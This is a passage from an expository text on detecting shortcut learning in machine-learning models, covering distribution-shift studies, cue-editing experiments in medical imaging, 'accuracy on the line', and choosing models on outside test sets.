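Researchers who know enough about how the data were collected can attribute parts of a performance gap to particular steps of the collection process. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) did this in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*. They studied networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using data from 53 patients, four medical centres and seven annotators. Like Li and colleagues with the radar images, they used Shapley values, here to divide the drop in performance between how centres made the scans and how annotators drew the outlines.

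When the annotator changed, annotation accounted for a 7.4% loss in overlap with the correct outline, and the scans for 1.6%. When the centre changed, the scans accounted for 6.5% and annotation for 2.6%. The larger loss came from the expected source each time, but the results had spreads of up to 9 points around these averages. With so few patients, the method is better for suggesting which cause to investigate than for measuring each cause's exact share.

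#### When the two sets hardly overlap

All these comparisons need inputs that could have come from either set. Zech and colleagues' network could tell NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays apart almost perfectly, so almost none of the raw images would be comparable. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) show that the usual definition of concept shift fails in such cases and propose a replacement.

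A developer can instead compare a few chosen features, but the choice of features affects the answer, as with the tanks. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) recommends a similar approach for images and text. Its method doesn't yet work for AUC. An average can also hide a large drop in performance in a small group, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that searches for such groups before trying to explain them.

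### Changing only the suspected cue

The strongest evidence of a shortcut comes from changing only the suspected cue in an input and checking whether the prediction changes. The example's label and difficulty stay the same, so none of the causes in the table can explain a consistent change. DeGrave and colleagues ran this test by swapping the markers on X-rays.

Dermatologists have run similar tests on networks that look for melanoma, a skin cancer. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined how the violet ink that doctors use to mark skin affects a network approved for medical use in Europe. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019), the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and led it to flag more harmless moles.

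In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues tested how scale bars, the small rulers that often appear in pictures of moles, affect a neural network's diagnosis of melanoma. Physician's Weekly reports that the network's AUC was 0.953 without scale bars and that adding one didn't significantly change its sensitivity. But four of the bars cut its specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, where 0% means it called every harmless mole a melanoma.

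Only two of the bars significantly lowered the AUC, to as low as 0.520. The others that caused false alarms may have raised most scores together without changing their order. The bars probably had this effect because doctors more often measure moles that worry them, which would have made a ruler a useful cue in the training pictures.

An edit can also change a model's prediction just because the edited image looks strange. A shortcut should shift the prediction in a particular direction, with the associated label becoming more likely when the cue is added and less likely when it is removed. Editing an irrelevant patch of the same size provides a control. The edit also has to change only the cue being tested, unlike the cropping of ObjectNet's pictures, which removed clutter and background together.

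A shortcut can greatly lower accuracy on edited pictures yet explain little of the gap between test sets, because the cue may seldom mislead in the second set. In the tank example, the shortcut's contribution is 0.48 times the accuracy lost when the sky changes from agreeing with the label to conflicting with it. If repainting the skies this way lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 75%, the sky explains 0.48 × 20 = 9.6 points of the gap. If the measured gap is 15 points, the other 5.4 must come from something else.

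### An order for the checks

A developer who already suspects a cue that is easy to edit can start with the last step. Otherwise it makes sense to begin with the checks that need no new data:

1. Calculate the margin of error, and collect more examples if it is nearly as large as the gap.
2. Compare sensitivity, specificity and AUC in the two sets, to see whether class balance or a badly placed threshold explains the loss.
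3. Have the same people relabel a random sample of both sets without seeing the model's answers, then score the model again.
4. Give people a shuffled mixture of both sets, with the same information as the model.
5. Look for unfamiliar inputs and divide what remains of the gap, using features that someone can interpret.
6. Read the remaining mistakes for possible cues, then change those cues one at a time. If no prediction moves, that clears only the cues tested.

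## When the second data set contains the same shortcut

The checks in the previous section apply when a model scores lower on the second test set. But a model can keep its score and still rely on a shortcut if the accidental cue also predicts the label there. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that some cues shared by their two COVID-19 collections had this effect.

Suppose again that tanks are partly hidden, so their shape gives the right answer 85% of the time, while the sky gives the right answer 98% of the time in the original photographs. If a second army has the same habits about when it photographs tanks, the sky rule scores 98% again, and there is no gap between the two scores. If the second army follows those habits more consistently, so that the sky is right 99% of the time, the sky rule scores higher than it did on the original photographs.

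A weaker link between sky and label may not expose the shortcut either. If the sky predicts the correct label 90% of the time in the second set, the sky rule has a gap of 8 points, which a careful developer might look into. But it still beats the shape rule by 5 points, so a developer who picks the model with the highest score on the second set will pick the shortcut. The shape rule scores higher only when the sky predicts the correct label less than 85% of the time.

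*From Approximation to Emergence* makes the same point about training data. If a shortcut correlates equally with the label in every training source, nothing in the data shows that the correlation is unstable.

### Ten question-answering models, ranked twice

*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examines whether outside data sets detect shortcuts that researchers already know about. It studies extractive question answering, a task in which a model picks out the words in a passage that answer a question. The researchers compared ten models trained on SQuAD, the usual training set for the task. Five were among the most downloaded models of their kind, and the researchers trained the other five themselves.

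They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five outside data sets that earlier studies had used to test generalisation. They also ranked them by how much they relied on five known shortcuts:

- picking an answer close to words from the question
- picking an answer that matches rare words in the question
- picking an answer that shares any words with the question
- picking the first phrase of the right type, such as the first person's name after "who"
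- picking an answer of a typical length

To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's own test examples into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, then calculated the percentage drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. The average drop across the five shortcuts ranged from 3.6% to 7.2%.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. With ten models, there are 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.81 means about 41 are in the same order. A τ of 0.09 means about 25 are, which is close to chance. The last column below comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers trained one type of model on each data set and measured its reliance on shortcuts in the same way.

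| Data set | Agreement with the ranking by shortcuts (τ) | Average drop for a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (original test set) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Three of the outside sets did slightly better than the original test set at identifying the models that relied least on shortcuts, and two did much worse. With only ten models, the difference between 0.70 and 0.81 could easily be chance, but the difference between 0.70 and 0.09 probably isn't. The comparison may slightly favor the original test set, because the shortcut scores come from the same SQuAD examples.

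A developer who chose the best model on Natural Questions would get T5-Large, which had an average drop of 4.7%. ELECTRA-Large, the model that relied least on shortcuts, had a drop of 3.6% and tied for first place on the original test. The harm would be small here, since the two drops differ by only about a point. T5-Large also ranked first on NewsQA, although the NewsQA ranking agreed well with the shortcut ranking overall. One shortcut also seemed to help on Natural Questions, where models that relied more on answer length tended to score higher (τ = −0.47).

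The last column of the table shows that models trained on the outside sets learned the same shortcuts. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD. Even the models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA relied significantly on three or four of the seven shortcuts that Štefánik and colleagues checked in this experiment.

However, shared shortcuts don't fully explain why some of these tests work badly. The model trained on TriviaQA was among the most reliant on shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was the best test. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format matters more. Passages in SearchQA contain markers between sections, and those in Natural Questions contain references, so scores on these sets may mostly reflect how well a model handles unfamiliar formatting. The study covers only one task and only shortcuts that were already known.

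### Accuracy on the line

The models with the best original scores usually do well on a second data set too, though we might expect them to do badly if harmful shortcuts were common. The ranking of models hardly changed on the rebuilt ImageNet, and Miller, Taori and colleagues found the same regularity in many other cases in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and compared their original and second scores after converting both to standard deviations on a normal curve.

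The scores often lay almost exactly on a straight line. Such a line explained 99.6% of the variation in scores on the rebuilt ImageNet and 98.4% on satellite images taken in later years than the training images. Training a model for longer or on more data from the original source only moved it along the line.

One exception was Camelyon17, a data set for detecting tumours in tissue slides, whose second test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the original test scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Miller and colleagues say that not all second test sets show a linear relationship between original and new accuracy, and that researchers shouldn't work only on improving original accuracy.

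Others went further and concluded that shortcuts which raise the original score but lower the second must be rare. A large later study by Wenzel and colleagues reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and advised people who want robust models to focus mainly on the original score.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the line. A group of tank detectors could all use only the sky and differ in how reliably they tell grey from blue. If the sky's colour predicted the correct label for 90% of the photos in the second set, the detectors that read it best would score highest on both tests. The scores would form a perfect rising line even though all the detectors rely on the shortcut.

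The theory that Miller and colleagues offer for the line also leaves shortcuts out. They treat the two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The second collection process changes the distance between the centres by a factor α and the spread by a factor γ, and also shifts the centres along a random direction. They proved that for a linear classifier,

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(second accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(original accuracy)

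With α/γ = 0.7, a model with an original accuracy of 90% would get about 82% on the second set. The random shift has almost no effect because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the direction the classifier relies on. But when a shortcut stops working, the data shifts along a direction that the classifier does rely on. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. Taking the second set of photographs in different weather could accidentally have the same effect.

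### Better originally, worse elsewhere

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for cases where models do worse on other data as their scores on the original data improve. They returned to Camelyon17, took ten networks that its makers had trained with different random seeds, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. They also used a method that trains 24 copies of this layer in parallel and penalises them for relying on the same features, which produced a much wider range of scores.

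For several of the starting networks, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with original accuracy and then fell. Earlier studies had missed the fall, probably because they compared the wrong models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained normally for ten passes and plotted all ten starting networks together, the pattern disappeared, because the original scores were nearly identical and differences between the networks hid it.

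They also found inverse patterns, to different extents, on four of five other data sets, this time without the special training method. One of the clearest patterns was on Waterbirds, whose makers pasted pictures of birds onto land and water backgrounds, so not all of this evidence comes from natural data. On Camelyon17, the original scores of normally trained models varied very little, and the pattern is obvious only with models that few developers would train. The researchers accept that they can't say how common inverse patterns are, but they have shown that the patterns occur and that a study limited to models with the best original scores can't find them.

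Whether the line rises or falls also depends on things other than the shortcut. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label, but less strongly in the second set than in the original. When some training labels were wrong and the networks were trained long enough to fit them, networks that scored higher on the original set tended to score lower on the second. With clean labels, or with training stopped early, the line rose as usual. The colour cue was available in all of these cases, so a rising line can't show that the models ignored it.

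Where accuracy on the line holds, developers without labels for the second set can estimate a model's accuracy on it from how often pairs of models agree. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that this method breaks down when the data contains a shortcut, and that agreement is then higher than accuracy. That makes sense, because models that rely on the same shortcut make the same mistakes.

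### How far the link has to weaken

A second test set can help find shortcuts only if the link between the shortcut cue and the label changes enough. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for this. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), states one condition in words. The accidental link must either reverse in the second set or become weak enough compared with the noise.

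A simplified calculation shows what "sufficiently" can mean. Suppose that each cue gives a reading that varies around its average on a normal curve, independently of the other cue once the label is fixed. Used alone, the intended cue is right 84% of the time in both sets, and the accidental cue is right 98% of the time in the original set. A model that combines the two in the best way for the original data scores 98.7% there. On the second set, the scores would be:

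| Accidental cue alone | Model that uses both cues | Model that uses only the intended cue |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99% | 84% |
| 84% | 91% | 84% |
| 73% | 84% | 84% |
| 50% | 67% | 84% |
| 2% | 9% | 84% |

The second set ranks the models correctly only if the accidental cue alone is right less than about 73% of the time. The cue's link to the label has to weaken a lot, though it doesn't have to reverse. This threshold is well below the intended cue's 84% accuracy because the model that uses both cues still gets some help from the intended one.

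*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives an example with coloured digits from three sources. The correlation between colour and label was +90% in the first source, +80% in the second and −90% in the third. Standard methods were accurate on the first two and did badly on the third. A researcher who had tested only on the +80% source would have thought that relying on colour was harmless.

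Salaudeen and colleagues audited data sets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used suites for testing models on new sources, and found that most resemble the +80% source in that they still show accuracy on the line. They call such data sets "misspecified" for measuring robustness to shortcuts. This would explain the long-standing puzzle of why methods designed to avoid shortcuts rarely beat ordinary training on these suites. A method that ignores the accidental cues loses accuracy if those cues still work in the second set.

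Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the team advises researchers to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is a reasonable first filter, but a line can also disappear for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. When Miller and colleagues added simple random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, a line explained only 44% of the variation in scores, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. So when a benchmark has no line, researchers still need to check that the link between a suspected cue and the label changes. *OoD Bench* (2022) similarly separates data sets that contain new kinds of images from those in which a cue's link to the label changes.

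### Looking for bad subsets within a good average

A second test set can also contain many examples on which a shortcut fails and still show a rising line overall. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find these examples:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the original data and record each one's original accuracy.
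2. Record which second-set examples each model gets right.
3. Choose how many examples to select.
4. Search for a subset of that size on which original accuracy and second accuracy have the lowest possible correlation.

The table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower:

| Data set | Second test set | Examples | Largest such subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | another hospital system | 71,433 | 77% |
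| CivilComments (toxic comments) | other demographic groups | 52,823 | 47% |
| Camelyon17 | hospital 5 | 146,722 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs) | another photograph collection | 2,656 | 30% |
| Camelyon17 | hospital 4 | 129,838 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | another camera location | 6,122 | 25% |
| PACS (pictures of objects) | sketches | 3,929 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of X-rays but −0.60 on the selected 77%. This is possible because accuracy on the full set is a weighted average of accuracy on the selected images and on the rest. If better models lose one point on 77% of the images but gain four on the other 23%, they gain slightly overall.

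#### Could the search create the pattern?

Choosing examples because they give a negative correlation will tend to produce one. With tens of thousands of examples, there will always be some that the weaker models happened to get right and the stronger ones got wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues used several controls to check that this wasn't the explanation.

The researchers' most important precaution was to divide the models into separate groups. They chose the subset using one group and calculated the reported correlation using other models, so that lucky answers by models in the first group could not affect it. Similar networks might still share mistakes, so the researchers also chose the subset using some families of network and tested it with others. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusion held.

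Other ways of choosing examples didn't reverse the correlation. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so general difficulty isn't enough to reverse it. Choosing the images least like the training images, as measured by the image-and-text model CLIP, often gave positive correlations. Rank correlations gave similar results, which rules out a few extreme models as the cause. Subsets of different sizes, each chosen separately, overlapped more than arbitrary subsets would.

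These controls make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't prove that shortcuts are the cause. The researchers held out models, not images, so they showed that new models fail on the same images, but not that anyone could predict which new images models will fail on. Wrong labels could also produce the pattern. If a picture of a bobcat is labeled "coyote", a better model is more likely to answer "bobcat" and be marked wrong, and the same would happen with new models and new families of network. Examples that nearly every model gets wrong wouldn't reveal this, because the pattern needs examples on which weak and strong models differ. Having experts relabel a sample of the selected images would be a good way to test whether wrong labels are responsible.

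The content of the subsets gives some support to the shortcut explanation. In the wildlife pictures, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out resembled the training pictures, such as a centred bobcat in daylight. In one X-ray subset, one category of conditions around the lungs was more common than in the full set (68% against 61%), and the proportions of men and women and of patients with medical devices also differed. But when the researchers had AI models describe the subsets, one description suggested for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers acknowledge that these descriptions were unreliable and that people may be unable to see some of the cues.

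### When a model has seen most of the web

We can call one data set "original" and another "second" only if we know what the model trained on. For a model trained on billions of web pages or images, often nobody outside the company that built it knows what the training data contains, and it may include the benchmark itself.

Salaudeen and colleagues encountered this problem when they used the OODSelect subsets to test models trained on images and text from the web. The correlations were no longer negative and ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The researchers warn against concluding that these models are free of the shortcuts. The models had no special training on either the original or the selected images, so both sets might differ equally from their training data. Many of the data sets are public, so the training data might instead cover both equally well.

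Miller and colleagues applied models trained on ImageNet directly to CIFAR-10 and a rebuilt version of it. Neither test set was collected with these models' training data, and the accuracy gap between the two test sets was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10. Some gap remained, which suggests that the rebuilt set is also somewhat harder for current methods.

Even a moderate amount of earlier training can blur the comparison. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that test information can leak in through the labelled data that most networks are first trained on. It recommends training from scratch or starting from a network trained without labels, and using several test sets. That works for research on training methods, but it doesn't help someone who has to judge a finished commercial model.

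A model can't have memorised the answers to test examples collected after its training ended, but those examples may still reflect habits that people share across the web, such as centring the object in a photograph. More training data of the same kind won't help either. Teney and colleagues cite evidence that CLIP's robustness comes more from the mix of its training data than from the amount.

### Choosing a model on the second test set

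Using a second test set to choose between models can spoil it as a test, just as reusing the original test set can, because part of the winner's lead is luck. Luck matters more when the test set is small, as second test sets often are. If 100 models each have a true accuracy of 80%, the best score among them on 500 examples will be about 84.5%.

The problem is worse when few examples conflict with the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for removing known shortcuts, with settings chosen by accuracy on groups within a validation set. Every corrected model scored much higher on the validation set than on the final test. On one data set of faces, the setting chosen by validation score did worse on the final test than another the researchers had tried. With only two examples in the rarest group, a model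 can get both right by chance and be chosen for it.

Researchers have been misled in the same way about whole families of methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare training methods under the same conditions, including the rule for choosing the final model. With careful tuning, ordinary training did as well as methods designed to handle new data sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that such a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose a model. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

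Choosing by the original score instead also has a drawback. Miller and colleagues recommend it where accuracy on the line holds, since the model that does best on the original data is then also the best elsewhere. But Teney and colleagues point out that if the accuracies are inversely related, this method discards the models that would do best on new data. Nobody can then notice the mistake, because no model with a lower original score is left to test.

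The safest solution is to choose a model using one outside set and run the final test on another, collected by a different process. Splitting one outside set into random halves for these two steps would keep a lucky choice from inflating the final score, but both halves would contain the same shortcuts. If the second army's photographs have the usual grey skies, a model that uses the sky rule will score well on the half used for choosing and again on the half used for testing.

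### What several unlike processes add

Each additional collection process makes it more likely that a shortcut will fail in at least one test. A model that relies on a shortcut can do well at a hospital with different scanners, in a period with different treatment habits, and in a country with different patients only if the shortcut works in all three. But testing at three hospitals with the same scanners, staff training and referral rules adds little to testing at one.

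The number of sources matters as well as how much they differ. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) proposes identifying accidental cues by measuring how much a trained model's sensitivity to each feature varies between sources. In the linear setting the paper analyses, this sensitivity varies for accidental cues but not for intended ones. The method gives no signal with fewer than three sources, or if the sources differ symmetrically. The signal also shrinks with the fourth power of the difference between sources, so halving the difference makes it 16 times weaker.

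The same pattern appears when models are trained on the coloured digits. The three existing sources had correlations between colour and label of +90%, +80% and −90%. Adding a fourth source at +70% left the worst result far from the typical one. Adding one at −80% instead brought the two results much closer together, because the models could then learn from another source in which the usual link was reversed.

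Such data is often impractical to collect on purpose, but events sometimes produce it. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for "natural interventions" such as a pandemic, which can change who comes to a hospital and how staff treat them. Test sets from before and after the change may differ more usefully than two sets from different hospitals in the same month.

Results on each data set have to be reported separately, because an average can hide the low score on the only set that exposed the shortcut. Suppose four armies test the two tank detectors, and only the fourth photographs tanks in all kinds of weather. The sky rule scores 98%, 98%, 98% and 50%, an average of 86%. The shape rule scores 85% on all four sets, so its average is lower, although its worst score is 35 points higher.
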